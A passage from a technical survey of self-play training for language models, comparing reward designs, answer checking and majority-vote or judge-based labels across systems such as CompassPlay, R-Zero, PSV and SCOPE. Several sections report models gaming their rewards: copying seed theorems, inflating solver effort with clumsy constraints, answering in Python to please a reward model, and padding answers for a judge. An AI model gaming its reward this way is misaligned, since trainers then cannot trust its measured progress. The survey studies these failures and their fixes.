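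Let $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ref}}(\theta)$ be the solver's loss on correct solutions to the reference problems. The loss is lower when a solver with weights $\theta$ gives those solutions a higher probability. Let $g(x)$ be the gradient of the solver's loss on a verified solution to a new problem $x$. A training step of size $\eta$ on that solution changes the weights to $\theta - \eta g(x)$, and its benefit is the resulting fall in the reference loss:

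$$U(x) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{ref}}(\theta) - \mathcal{L}_{\text{ref}}(\theta - \eta g(x))$$

For a small step, a first-order expansion approximates the second term:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ref}}(\theta - \eta g(x)) \approx \mathcal{L}_{\text{ref}}(\theta) - \eta \langle g(x), g_{\text{ref}} \rangle$$

where $g_{\text{ref}}$ is the gradient of the reference loss and the angle brackets denote the inner product. Substituting this gives

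$$U(x) \approx \eta \langle g(x), g_{\text{ref}} \rangle$$

The inner product grows with the length of $g(x)$ as well as its alignment with the reference. CompassPlay therefore divides by both lengths and rewards the cosine of the angle between the gradients:

$$r(x) = \frac{\langle g(x), g_{\text{ref}} \rangle}{\|g(x)\| \, \|g_{\text{ref}}\|}$$

Suppose the model has only two weights and the reference gradient is (1, 0). A problem with gradient (1, 0) has an inner product of 1 and a cosine of 1 with it. A problem with gradient (2, 4) has a larger inner product, 2, but a cosine of only 0.45, because most of its update goes in another direction.

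Using the cosine departs from the derivation, under which the second problem would lower the reference loss more for the same $\eta$, but experiments support it. In two otherwise identical runs, the cosine finished 2.3 points ahead of the inner product on coding and 3.0 ahead on mathematics, although the inner product led on mathematics until about step 160. The derivation also assumes that the solver takes a step towards imitating a correct solution, whereas the solver learns by reinforcement. Replacing the imitation gradients with estimates of the reinforcement learning gradient lowered accuracy. When both sides of the comparison used these estimates, compute rose from 93 to 161 GPU-hours.

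CompassPlay still uses the pass rate to decide which problems are eligible for the cosine reward. The solver must get a problem right on some but not all of eight attempts.

The main experiment used Absolute Zero's programming tasks and a 7-billion-parameter coding model. The reference was a fixed set of 32 MATH problems with correct solutions. The solver did not train on these problems, and they never appeared in the proposer's prompt. The table gives average accuracy late in training on three coding and five mathematics benchmarks, with the standard deviation over three runs where available.

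| Proposer's reward | Coding | Mathematics | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (one run) | 55.0 | 48.0 | 70 |
| Difficulty | 56.9 ± 0.7 | 47.7 ± 1.1 | 71 |
| Gradient cosine | 58.4 ± 0.2 | 50.4 ± 2.9 | 95 |

CompassPlay beat the difficulty reward by 1.5 points on coding and 2.7 on mathematics. The coding result is more reliable, because the gain on mathematics is smaller than the spread between CompassPlay's own runs. CompassPlay also had more information in the mathematics comparison, since the difficulty reward doesn't use the 32 solved mathematics problems. Computing gradients also takes time, and after about 70 GPU-hours of training with each reward, CompassPlay led by 1.0 point on coding and 0.7 on mathematics.

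*CompassPlay* compares its method with one run of a reimplemented SOAR, which took 109 GPU-hours for 20 rounds, while CompassPlay took 95 for 200 steps. Each SOAR round required 16 short training runs, but the 256 problems in it received only two to four distinct reward values. The reimplemented SOAR finished with 42.2% on coding and 33.2% on mathematics, below the untrained model's 46.6% and 40.5%. These scores are weak evidence of the accuracy SOAR can reach, because the original experiments allowed up to 200 rounds on a different kind of task and the reimplementation changed the method in five ways. The difference in compute is more convincing, at about 5.5 GPU-hours per SOAR round and 0.5 per CompassPlay step.

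### Copying the reference

A second experiment, in the formal language Lean, exposed a weakness in the cosine reward. The proposer saw a theorem that the solver had already proved (the seed) and wrote a related theorem. The reference gradient came from the solver's proof of the seed, so the proposer could match it most easily by writing the seed again.

By iteration 75, 96% of the eligible new theorems were near-copies, meaning that their token overlap with their seeds was above 0.8. Token overlap is the number of distinct tokens (short pieces of text) that two statements share, divided by the number that appear in either. With a difficulty reward, the share of near-copies had fallen below 1% by iteration 40. In a separate check at iteration 39 of the cosine run, 77.5% of the eligible theorems were identical to their seeds apart from names and spacing.

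Multiplying the cosine by one minus the token overlap gives exact copies zero reward, and this largely stopped the copying. The share of near-copies stayed below 0.5% from iteration 60 to the end of the run at iteration 150. Rewarding novelty alone also prevented copying, but averaged over iterations 15 to 115, that solver had proved 7.9 fewer target theorems than one trained with the difficulty reward. The solver trained with the combined reward had proved 13.6 more than the difficulty-reward solver, and the one trained with the plain cosine had proved 3.1 more despite the copies.

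With the combined reward, the solver took 2,787 GPU-hours to prove as many of the 3,323 target theorems as it proved in 4,652 GPU-hours with the difficulty reward, which is 40% less compute. By iteration 150, it had proved only slightly more theorems with the combined reward (2,031) than with the difficulty reward (2,010). Progress had slowed so much by then that a small lead in theorems corresponded to a large lead in time. Each figure comes from a single run.

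If the proposer's prompt contains a problem that already scores well, the proposer may copy it. Similarly, in early tests of SOAR, the proposer often copied example questions, so Sundaram and colleagues removed the examples from its prompt.

### The effort of optimisation software

A pass rate measures a problem's difficulty relative to the current solver, so as the solver improves, problems must become harder to keep the same pass rate. Mathematical optimisation software provides a fixed scale because it does not learn, and it records how much work each problem took.

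Singla, Pareek and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching LLMs to Generate Challenging MILP Instances via Solver Feedback*, used that record to train a proposer called OptiScribe. It writes mixed-integer linear programs, in which the task is to minimise or maximise a linear quantity under linear constraints and some variables must be whole numbers. Choosing which warehouses to open is a typical example. The software works in three main stages:

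- It ignores the whole-number requirement and solves the easier "relaxed" problem, which gives an optimistic bound on the answer.
- It adds constraints called cuts, which tighten the bound without removing any valid whole-number solution.
- It closes the remaining gap by splitting the problem into cases, called nodes.

OptiScribe's difficulty score combines the number of nodes $N$ with the gap that remains after the cuts, as a percentage of the true optimum:

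$$H = 0.75 \, \frac{\log N}{\log 5000} + 0.25 \, \frac{\text{gap}}{10\%}$$

Each fraction has a maximum of 1. A problem that takes 100 nodes and has a gap of 3% scores 0.75 × 0.54 + 0.25 × 0.3 ≈ 0.48. This score makes up 70% of the reward, and the rest depends on whether the problem keeps to the requested size and has an unusual structure. The reward is zero if the problem has no solution or fails other validity checks.

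The gap must be measured after the cuts, because a proposer can make the earlier gap large with clumsy constraints. Suppose a warehouse ships 50 units and a constraint limits shipments to 10,000 times $z$, where $z$ is 1 if the warehouse is open and 0 if it is closed. The relaxed problem can set $z$ to 0.005 and pay only 0.5% of the opening cost. Its bound is then far too optimistic, even though the real decision is no harder. Singla and colleagues trained a proposer with the optimisation program HiGHS and measured difficulty before the cuts. The proposer wrote many constraints of this kind. HiGHS could solve at most 6% of the resulting problems without splitting them into cases, but two other programs, SCIP and Gurobi, solved between a third and more than half that way, so much of the difficulty was specific to HiGHS.

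Trained with the corrected reward and SCIP as the solver, a 12-billion-parameter proposer wrote warehouse-style problems whose median node count was 1.7 to 5.0 times that of the untrained model's problems. For Max-Cut, a problem about dividing a network in two, the ratio was 1.9 to 4.5. The trained model's problems generally remained the hardest when HiGHS and Gurobi solved them. Singla and colleagues wanted test problems for optimisation software and did not train a language model to solve them, so the experiment does not show whether solver effort predicts learning.

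Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play*, do train a solver on optimisation problems. In their system, OPT-Zero, one language model writes a problem with a mathematical formulation and code, then tries to reconstruct the formulation and code from the verbal description alone. The proposer's reward is a product of three factors:

$$R = R_{\text{valid}} \times R_{\text{correct}} \times R_{\text{struct}}$$

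The reward has three parts. The first is 1 if optimisation software finds a finite optimum and 0 otherwise. The second reduces the reward if the proposer's own code gives a different result. The third scores the problem's structure, for example how many constraints matter and how strongly shared variables connect them. The solver's pass rate affects the reward indirectly, because problems of medium difficulty set a new target for the structure score after each iteration. Jiang and colleagues report that this reward outperformed one based on the solve rate.

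### Training only the solver

The possible gain from any of these rewards depends on how well an unrewarded proposer does. In *Absolute Zero*, training the proposer raised the overall score only from 45.4 to 46.8. Zhao and colleagues suggested that the proposer and solver roles might interfere because they share one model.

In the comparable run in *CompassPlay*, adding the difficulty reward also had a small effect, raising coding accuracy by 1.9 points and lowering mathematics accuracy by 0.3. In *Absolute Zero*, it had raised coding by 0.4 points and mathematics by 2.4. The two experiments used different variants of Qwen2.5-7B and different benchmarks, and each ran the solver-only version once, so the difference between their results may be mostly noise.

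R-Zero gained more from training its proposer. Its 4-billion-parameter solver averaged 49.9 on mathematics benchmarks with a trained proposer and 45.0 with an untrained one. Three other models gained between 1.5 and 1.8 points. One possible reason for the larger gain is that R-Zero's proposer is a separate model, so it does not change without training, unlike the one in *Absolute Zero*.

Leaving the proposer unrewarded in *CompassPlay*'s experiment only reduced compute from 71 GPU-hours to 70, because that run still estimated every problem's pass rate. A system that never used these estimates could skip them. In the run with the difficulty reward, estimating pass rates took up most of a phase that lasted 72 of the 163 seconds in each training step.

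## Checking problems and computing answers by execution or proof

A model that writes a hard problem may get its own answer wrong. Many systems therefore leave the answer to a computer, which can often find it with far less effort than reasoning would take. The following program halves a number if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and counts the steps until it reaches 1:

```python
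def f(n):
    steps = 0
    while n != 1:
        n = n // 2 if n % 2 == 0 else 3 * n + 1
        steps += 1
    return steps
```

For an input of 27, Python returns 111 almost instantly. A language model that predicts the output without running the code has to follow all 111 steps correctly. The model that wrote the program doesn't need to know the answer, so it can pose problems that it cannot reliably solve.

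Similarly, finding a proof may take a long search, but a proof checker only has to test each step of the finished proof against fixed rules.

Checking solutions usually takes a small share of the total time. When Jiang and colleagues tested their model on optimisation problems, one GPU took 3,813 seconds to generate 23,872 candidate solutions. Checking them all in parallel took 172 seconds, about 4% of the total time.

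### Running a program

In *Absolute Zero*, each proposed program and input goes through four steps:

1. Python runs the program on the input. If the program raises no error and returns something, the system records the output.
2. The system rejects the program if it uses any of 15 forbidden modules and functions, which the proposer's prompt also lists.
3. Python runs the program on the same input again, and the system rejects it if the two outputs differ.
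4. The system stores the program, the input and the output as a valid problem.

Some entries on the forbidden list, such as `subprocess`, could let a program interfere with the machine. Others, such as `random`, `time` and `datetime`, would make its output change from run to run. The list also includes `hashlib` and `bcrypt`, which compute cryptographic hashes. With hashes, the proposer could easily write problems that Python answers at once but no one could work out by reasoning.

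For program-writing tasks, every input the proposer supplies must produce a valid output. The accompanying description is not checked, so a program that adds even numbers could enter the pool with a description saying it adds odd ones.

The procedure guarantees that the program returned the stored output both times it ran on this input. When the task is to predict the output, the solver is given the same program that Python ran, so no translation between question and answer can introduce an error. The system marks answers by comparing Python values rather than text, so {1, 2} and {2, 1} count as the same set.

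The procedure does not test whether a problem is worth solving. Even a program that only returns its own input meets every condition.

### What two runs miss

Zhao and colleagues define an acceptable program as one that always gives the same output for the same input, however often it runs. They approximate this with two runs to save computation. If a program produces its possible outputs with probabilities $q_1, q_2, \dots$, the chance that $k$ independent runs all agree is

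$$\sum_j q_j^k$$

If a program outputs the result of a fair coin flip, two runs give the same output with probability ½² + ½² = ½. If it gives one output in 99% of runs and another in 1%, the probability is 0.99² + 0.01² ≈ 0.98.

| Program's behaviour | Passes two runs | Passes five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Rolls a six-sided die | 16.7% | 0.08% |
| Flips a fair coin | 50% | 6.25% |
| Deviates in 10% of runs | 82% | 59% |
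| Deviates in 1% of runs | 98% | 95% |

Running a program five times instead of twice takes two and a half times as many executions. Five runs catch most programs whose output depends on a coin flip, but only slightly raise the chance of catching one whose output deviates in 1% of runs. Catching such a program with 95% probability would take about 300 runs.

The rare deviation does little harm. If the program passes two runs, the chance that the stored output is the unusual one is about 0.01%. A program that returns a coin flip does more harm, because its stored answer is arbitrary. A solver that guesses each side equally often has a pass rate of about 50%, so the proposer earns a reward for a problem that teaches no reasoning. If the task is to find an input that gives a certain output, the system marks the solver's answer by running the program again, so the marking is random too.

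The number of such programs in the pool also depends on how many the proposer writes. If 2% of otherwise acceptable programs returned either of two outputs with equal probability, two runs would reduce their share to about 1%, and five runs to about 0.13%. The ban on `random` and the clock modules probably keeps the initial share low.

Extra runs help only if the program could behave differently in them. Python randomises string hashes each time the interpreter starts, so a program that returns the first element of a set of strings can give different answers in different sessions without using any forbidden module. Runs in the same session will agree, whether there are two or five. The check also uses only the proposed input, so it can miss a program that is predictable on that input but random on others. This matters when the solver can choose its own input.

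### Proving that a program is correct

When the solver's answer is a program, running it on test cases can show that it is wrong but not that it is right. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a function that should recognise prime numbers but is tested only on the number 3, so a function that returns true only for 3 passes. A verifier is *sound* if it accepts only correct programs, which test cases cannot guarantee, and *complete* if it accepts every correct program.

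The PSV system uses proofs instead. Its proposer writes a specification for Verus, a tool that verifies Rust programs. The specification defines which inputs are allowed and what must be true of the output. The solver writes the program and any hints the proof needs, such as a statement that stays true on every pass through a loop. Verus turns the program and specification into logical conditions, which an automated prover tries to prove. If it succeeds, the program meets the specification for every allowed input.

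A specification for finding the largest number in a list might have three parts:

- The list is not empty.
- No number in the list is larger than the result.
- The result appears in the list.

If the proposer leaves out the last part, a program that always returns 2,147,483,647, the largest 32-bit integer, satisfies the specification, and Verus would correctly accept it. If the conditions on the input contradict each other, any program satisfies the specification, because no inputs are allowed. The proof guarantees that the program meets the specification, but the specification may be trivial or may not describe what its author intended.

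Before the solver starts, PSV checks the specification alone by attaching a dummy program and instructing Verus to ignore the dummy's contents. This catches specifications that are not valid Verus. Wilf and colleagues write that it also confirms logical consistency, but Verus does not verify the dummy, so an impossible specification, such as one requiring a result both above and below zero, would also pass this check. Impossible specifications waste computation but don't corrupt the training data, because no solution to them can pass verification.

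On average, 47.7% of the distinct specifications were valid. Without this check, the solver would also have made ten attempts at each invalid specification, which would have multiplied the compute used to generate solutions by 2.1 without improving accuracy.

Verus is sound but not complete, so it rejects some correct programs when it cannot find a proof. GRPO would give these programs a negative advantage, making the model less likely to write them again. PSV therefore uses rejection fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate verified solutions, at most one per problem, and leaves out everything else, including correct programs that Verus rejects.

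Wilf and colleagues started with a 3-billion-parameter coding model and 274 specifications translated from another verification language. After training, the model solved 25.3% of MBPP problems and 16.2% of HumanEval problems on a single attempt (both are programming benchmarks, adapted here for Verus). A model trained repeatedly on only the original specifications reached 11.0% on each. The full experiment took about 24 hours on eight GPUs.

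They then removed parts of the system one at a time. The table gives single-attempt accuracy, with the original 274 specifications in the first column.

| Version | Original set | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 65.6 | 25.3 | 16.2 |
| No difficulty labels in the proposer's prompt | 60.2 | 23.0 | 13.8 |
| Same example problems in every prompt | 55.0 | 20.3 | 14.3 |
| Training on unverified solutions too | 31.8 | 11.3 | 7.8 |

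Accuracy roughly halved without verification of the solutions. On two of the three sets, changing the examples in the prompt mattered more than the difficulty labels. With fresh examples, 45.3% of the proposed specifications were distinct, compared with 29.3% with fixed examples, and the solver had 2.26 times as many solvable problems to learn from.

The labels only loosely controlled the difficulty of the proposer's problems. The solver's average pass rate was 55% on problems requested as easy and 36% on those requested as hard. The standard deviations were about 40 percentage points or more, which means many "easy" problems were harder than many "hard" ones.

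Generating more problems helped when they resembled the test problems. Increasing proposals per round from 4,000 to 32,000 raised accuracy on MBPP from 21.8% to 32.0% but left accuracy on HumanEval at about 14%. When the loop started from HumanEval's specifications, without their solutions, more proposals raised accuracy there from 13.9% to 26.3%.

Spreading the proposals over several rounds also helped. With 1,000 proposals in a single round, the model solved 21.0% of the original set. With the same number spread over five rounds, it solved 42.3%, more than the 28.0% it reached with 4,000 proposals in one round. However, using five rounds also involves more attempts and more training, because the solver attempts the whole accumulated pool again in each round.

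### Problems stated in words

In PSV and in output prediction, the solver reads the same formal object that the computer checks. Many useful tasks instead start from a description in ordinary language, which can fail to match the formal version.

In Jiang and colleagues' OPT-Zero, the solver is given only a story, while the computer checks the proposer's formula. The system converts the formula into a model for Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, and rejects the formula if any expression is not linear. Gurobi then has 60 seconds to find an optimum and prove that nothing better exists. If it succeeds, that optimum becomes the stored answer, and the system counts any result within 1% of it as correct.

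One story from the first round of training concerns a factory with 120 units of raw material and 100 hours of labour:

| | Profit | Material | Labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product A | $5 | 2 units | 4 hours |
| Product B | $4 | 3 units | 2 hours |

The best plan in whole units is to make 8 of A and 34 of B, for a profit of $176. If fractional units were allowed, the best plan would be 7.5 of A and 35 of B, for $177.50. The difference is 0.85%, within the 1% tolerance, so if the stored answer is 176, a solver that omits the whole-unit requirement still gets credit.

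A worse error arises if the story omits a constraint that the formula includes, such as the labour limit. The best plan under the story is then to make 60 of A, for $300. Gurobi correctly solves the formula and returns $176, so the system marks a solver wrong even if it reads the story correctly and answers $300.

OPT-Zero has no direct test for such mismatches. It prompts the proposer to include every number in the story, and it excludes problems that the solver never gets right from the pool. A missing constraint would often make every attempt fail, so this exclusion probably removes many bad stories. But the same model is both proposer and solver, so a faulty story can pass if the model misreads a phrase the same way each time.

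Translation errors matter less in AlphaProof's training, because AlphaProof worked on the same formal statement that Lean checked.

OPT-Zero's results on problems it didn't generate suggest that most of its stories are good enough to learn from. Training raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on 1,492 test problems from 68.4% to 90.3%, counting answers within 5% as correct. The best earlier system, which used 50,000 annotated examples, reached 90.4%. The training run took about 292 GPU-hours.

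A problem can have a proved optimum and still be badly constructed. Singla and colleagues wanted hard test problems for optimisation software, so their check also rejects problems with unbounded continuous variables, an extreme range of coefficients, or constraints that use a very large number to tie many variables to one yes-or-no decision. Any of these can make a problem harder for the software to solve without making the underlying decision more difficult. Training with these conditions in the reward raised the share of feasible warehouse-style problems by 9 to 19 percentage points over the untrained 12-billion-parameter model.

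### Agent tasks that come with tests

No general-purpose program can decide whether an agent that handles returns or books flights has done what the customer asked. In the system of Zhou and colleagues, each task therefore comes with its own checking function, a sample solution and three failed attempts. If a part does not work, the system sends the error message back to the proposer, which can revise the task.

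These tests show that the task is possible and that the function distinguishes at least some wrong actions from a right one. They do not show that the function matches the instruction, because the same model wrote both.

One of the researchers examined the agent's attempts at 50 tasks produced under each version of the checks. Requiring each task to have a passing sample solution removed many impossible tasks but increased the number that rewarded the agent for doing the wrong thing. A checking function that accepts anything also accepts the sample solution, so lenient functions pass this filter more often than strict ones.

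The effect can be large. In the simulated shop, only about one in five tasks with a working checking function had a solution that passed. Suppose 5% of the working functions accepted everything. All of their tasks would be kept, compared with about 20% of the whole group, so their share would rise from 5% to about 25% of the tasks kept.

The failed attempts correct this, because a function that accepts everything wrongly accepts them too. With them in place, the researcher found no wrongly rewarded attempts in a sample of 50, though that result is consistent with a true rate of up to about 6%. Many attempts still failed through no fault of the agent, mostly because the instructions were incomplete.

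The filter also made tasks from the 8-billion-parameter model more alike in difficulty, as measured by the length of the sample solution. With a 70-billion-parameter proposer, the distribution changed little. A strict check may therefore narrow the range of tasks when the proposer is weak, because a weak model can write only certain kinds correctly.

This kind of checking also takes much more compute than running a short program, because the proposer has to explore the environment and write several working pieces of code for each task. Generating the tasks for the shop took 256 GPU-hours, the agent's attempts at them took 192, and the training itself took 24.

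### Valid problems and useful problems

A problem is *valid* if it is well formed and the system can mark answers to it correctly. It is *useful* if training on it makes the solver better at something that matters. A problem's validity does not change during training, but its usefulness can, because it depends on what the solver can already do.

To measure how much the two can differ, Jiang and colleagues took all the problems that Gurobi had confirmed over 15 rounds of training, before any selection by difficulty, and counted how many of the solver's eight attempts at each were correct.

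| Correct attempts | Share of confirmed problems |
|---|---|
| 0 | 55.7% |
| 1 to 6 | 32.3% |
| 7 or 8 | 12.0% |

OPT-Zero discards problems with zero or eight correct attempts, so between 32% and 44% of the confirmed problems were eligible for its pool. The 55.7% that the solver never got right are probably a mix of sound stories that are too hard for the current solver and stories that do not match their formulas. Neither Gurobi nor the pass rate can separate the two. Discarding both protects the solver from wrong answers, but it may remove problems that would have become useful later.

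*Absolute Zero*, by contrast, adds every valid problem to its pool, including those that earned the proposer no reward. If a batch has too few new valid problems, the system fills it with random ones from the pool, some of which the model may no longer learn from.

Testing whether a problem is useful takes more computation than testing whether it is valid, because the solver must attempt it repeatedly, whereas one run of Gurobi or two of Python can determine the answer. In OPT-Zero, though, generating the problems and making eight attempts at each took only 5.2 of the run's 73 hours.

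A valid problem of suitable difficulty may still have little to do with the skills the trainer wants. Proof checkers, for example, accept theorems that are correct but contrived. Zhou and colleagues compared 800 of their checked calculation tasks with 800 others that the same model wrote from handwritten examples resembling the test. For the second set, they kept only tasks on which 25% to 50% of the model's answers agreed, and inspected the results by hand. Training on the second set with the same algorithm produced a better agent. The two sets differed in relevance, difficulty and quality, so the experiment does not show which of these caused the improvement.

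## Answers from majority votes and judge models

A computer can't check the answers to most problems in ordinary language by running code or verifying a proof. Unless a document or a human-written problem supplies the answer, the system has to get it from a model. It can have the solver answer several times and treat the most common answer as correct, or it can have a judge model grade each answer.

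### Voting on the answer

In R-Zero, Huang and colleagues use the same ten-answer vote to label the solver's training questions and to reward the proposer. After each round of training the proposer, they have it write 8,000 candidate questions. The winning answer to each question becomes its *pseudo-label*, which the system treats as correct because the model's own samples agree on it, with no outside check. The system keeps a question only if between three and seven of the ten answers match the pseudo-label.

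The solver then trains on the remaining questions, receiving a reward of 1 for matching the pseudo-label and 0 otherwise. The proposer is also prompted to give a final answer, but the system uses the solver's vote as the label.

The lower limit removes questions whose answers vary widely. Wide variation often means that the question is ambiguous or the label is unreliable. The upper limit removes questions that are too easy to teach the solver much. It probably also removes many of the most reliable labels, since a nearly unanimous answer is more likely to be right than one with four votes out of ten.

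Removing the filter lowered a 4-billion-parameter model's average score after training from 49.1 to 47.4 in mathematics and from 31.2 to 26.7 in general reasoning. (The paper's text gives the second loss as over 6 points, but its table gives 4.5.) Before training, the model averaged 42.6 and 26.3, so training without the filter still produced most of the gain in mathematics but almost none of the gain in general reasoning. The filter controls both difficulty and label quality, and this experiment cannot separate the two effects.

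### A popular wrong answer

The filter measures agreement, so it cannot detect a mistake that the solver makes often. Suppose the solver gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time, one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, and other answers the remaining 10%. If the system breaks ties at random, the wrong answer wins a vote among ten sampled answers about 63% of the time.

The winning answer usually gets about five votes, so the question looks ideally difficult, and the proposer earns close to its maximum reward for writing it. The question passes the filter about 93% of the time, and in about 62% of those cases its label is wrong. More attempts would make a wrong label more likely, because the solver's most common answer is the wrong one. With 100 attempts, that answer wins about 85% of the time.

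When the most common answer to a question is wrong and a majority vote makes it the training label, GRPO gives that answer a positive advantage and the right answer a negative one. Training then makes the mistake more common.

### How often the vote is right

Huang and colleagues measured the accuracy of the pseudo-labels twice, each time treating a stronger model's answers as the truth.

| Iteration | Checked against GPT-4o | Checked against Gemini |
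|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.0% | 71.0% |
| 2 | 69.0% | 56.2% |
| 3 | 63.0% | 48.8% |
| 4 | – | 42.2% |

GPT-4o graded 200 questions per iteration, and Gemini graded a separate sample of 500. Either grader may be wrong on hard questions, so the exact levels are uncertain, but both columns fall by 16 to 22 points over the first three iterations.

The questions were getting harder. Judged against GPT-4o's answers, the solver from the first iteration answered 59% of that iteration's questions correctly, but only 47% of the third iteration's. Majority voting still helped, since the pseudo-labels for the third set were right 63% of the time, while the solver trained through that iteration scored 50.5% on the same questions.

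Larger models did not produce better labels. For models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, label accuracy started between 69% and 71% and fell to between 42% and 45% by the fourth iteration. The proposer's reward probably explains this. It favours questions on which about half of the solver's answers agree, so a more capable solver gets harder questions.

Labels were less accurate when the same model wrote and answered the questions, at 63.4% in the first iteration and 32.6% in the third. Huang and colleagues suspect a model is overconfident about questions it wrote itself. R-Zero's benchmark scores eventually declined too, though the researchers do not think label errors were the only cause.

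### From easy questions to hard ones

Pseudo-labels can also improve during training. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes EasyRL, which uses existing mathematics questions and has no proposer. The data included 2,000 easy questions with answers, rated 3 to 4.5 on a difficulty scale from 1 to 10, and 18,000 harder questions with their answers withheld, rated 5 to 10.

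The model first trains on the easy questions. It then answers each hard question twice, and if the two answers match, the system accepts that answer as the pseudo-label. If they differ, the model reviews its candidate answers and picks one. The system accepts this answer only if the candidates' entropy, a measure of how much they vary, is below a threshold. Questions that fail this test wait for a later round, when a better model tries them again.

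The published default entropy limit of 0.3 is hard to reconcile with two attempts, because two different answers have an entropy of ln 2 ≈ 0.69. In practice, the review step must use more attempts or a looser limit.

Over three rounds, answers to the hard questions agreed with each other more and became more accurate. Yu and colleagues plot these trends on a normalised scale, which shows the direction but not the percentages. The questions the system selected also became harder. For the 7-billion-parameter model, their average difficulty reached 7.4 in the third round, compared with 6.9 for the whole hard set.

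That model's average on five mathematics tests rose from 38.5 to 50.6. Ordinary training reached 43.3 with only the 2,000 easy answers and 49.5 with the answers to all 20,000 questions. The 1.1-point lead over training with all the answers is too small to mean much, since one more correct answer on each of the two smallest tests would produce a gap of about that size. But the lead over training with the easy answers alone is 7.3 points, so the pseudo-labels seem to have provided most of the benefit of the other 18,000 real answers.

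EasyRL's rising accuracy is compatible with R-Zero's falling accuracy because Yu and colleagues measured a model on a fixed set of questions, while Huang and colleagues measured labels on a new and harder set each time. R-Zero's solver also improved on a fixed set, with its accuracy on the first iteration's questions rising from 48% before training to 61% after three iterations. EasyRL has other advantages, since it draws its questions from a curated collection, includes human-checked answers in every round, and accepts the questions with the most agreement, many of which R-Zero would discard as too easy.

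### Grading open-ended answers

Majority voting works only when answers can match. Two good travel plans or essays will almost never be identical, so systems for such tasks use a judge model to score each answer.

Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, had one 3-billion-parameter Llama model write instructions as the proposer and respond to them as the solver. A fixed *reward model*, trained to predict which responses people prefer, scored the responses. The solver's reward was this score, and the proposer's reward was the negative of the solver's average score. The proposer's reward sets no upper limit on difficulty, so an impossible instruction can earn more than a useful one. After 1,000 iterations, one sample instruction was a request for a working submarine that could dive to 100 metres on the air in a single 12-litre scuba tank.

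The solver also exploited the judge. With one reward model, it learned to answer most instructions in Python, whether or not they called for a program. In response, Kuba and colleagues had a copy of the original model score each exchange on seven yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the instruction was clear and whether the response answered it. They added this score to both roles' rewards and report that training could then continue more or less indefinitely.

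On AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, GPT-4o compared each trained model's responses with the original model's. The self-trained model won 40.6% of the comparisons with the extra score and 40.1% without it, so the extra score barely changed the final result. A model trained on Alpaca, an existing set of instructions, won 40.9%. Kuba and colleagues treat a model compared with itself as equally likely to win, tie or lose, which gives a baseline win rate of about 33%. This experiment used a different reward model from the one that had rewarded Python.

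A judge can be more specific if it has information that the solver lacks. In *SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026), the proposer reads a Wikipedia page and writes a task, such as a request for a summary, a plan or a long answer to a question. The judge, a frozen copy of the original model, uses the same page to write a *rubric*, a list of criteria that it can mark as met or not met. The solver sees only the task and has to search for the information.

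A rubric for a task about why a bridge collapsed might require the answer to name the failed part, give the wind speed, explain the design error and describe the later repairs. An answer that meets three of these four criteria scores 0.75.

The proposer earns most when the solver's average score is 0.5, and the solver trains only on tasks with an average between 0.2 and 0.8. This resembles R-Zero's filter, with rubric scores in place of agreement. Kwan and colleagues found two further controls necessary:

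- The judge rejects tasks that are unrelated to the page or that do not clearly identify the people and things they mention. Without this gate, the proposer wrote generic tasks.
- Answers above a certain length lose part of their score. Without this penalty, the solver wrote longer and longer answers, because the judge tends to score them higher.

After three iterations, the models had improved about as much as models trained on roughly 9,000 curated prompts with rubrics written by stronger models. The table gives averages over eight open-ended benchmarks, graded by a separate OpenAI model.

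| Model | Before training | SCOPE | Curated prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.4 | 34.8 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.7 | 43.1 | 41.5 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 30.7 | 38.5 | 39.0 |

Scores on these benchmarks could rise partly because the grader rewards the same qualities as the training judge. This is less of a problem for short factual questions, which have known answers, and SCOPE raised the models' averages on them by 7.8 to 13.8 points. Some of that gain probably comes from better searching. Kwan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the rubrics limits the method more than the model's ability to grade against them does.

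### Training the judge

Once the solver's answers are better than a fixed judge can tell apart, the scores no longer show which answers to reinforce. Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*, therefore train the judge alongside the proposer and solver. Their judge is a reward model. To avoid reinforcing its existing errors, they train it on pairs of responses whose order they infer from how the system produced them:

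- In a *role pair*, the solver and the proposer answer the same task. The solver's response counts as better, because only the solver has trained to answer well.
- In a *subtask pair*, the solver answers a task in one go and also in parts, which the proposer combines. The combined response counts as better.

If the judge gives the supposedly better response a score of $s^+$ and the other a score of $s^-$, its loss is

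$$\log\left(1 + e^{-(s^+ - s^-)}\right)$$

The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.13 when the response assumed to be better leads by 2, and 2.13 when it trails by 2. Training therefore pushes the two scores apart in the assumed order, even if that order is wrong.

The assumed order was often wrong. Chu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 compare the responses in each pair. Its choice matched the assumed order in 87.9% of role pairs at first, but only about 66% later, when the tasks had become hard for both roles. For subtask pairs, agreement started at 21.1%, stayed below half for three iterations and later reached 70% to 80%. So in the first iteration, roughly four in five subtask pairs trained the judge to score the worse response higher.

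J-Zero improved despite these errors. The table gives the 4-billion-parameter model's averages on tasks with checkable answers or instructions, and on open-ended tasks.

| Training | Checkable | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| R-Zero | 49.6 | 12.7 |
| J-Zero with a frozen judge | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| J-Zero | 54.4 | 20.8 |

J-Zero scored 1.7 points higher on checkable tasks and 4.4 points higher on open-ended ones when its judge was trained rather than frozen. The two versions scored about the same for three iterations. The frozen-judge version then levelled off, while the full version kept improving through the tenth and last iteration. In the same experiments, R-Zero peaked after two iterations.

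Chu and colleagues describe J-Zero as using no data, but its judge starts as an 8-billion-parameter reward model that other researchers had already trained on preference data. R-Zero doesn't use such a model. With the judge frozen, J-Zero still beat R-Zero by 3.1 points on checkable tasks, about two-thirds of the full method's lead. Much of J-Zero's advantage on these tasks may therefore come from the outside preference data used to train the judge.

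### How many wrong rewards training can absorb

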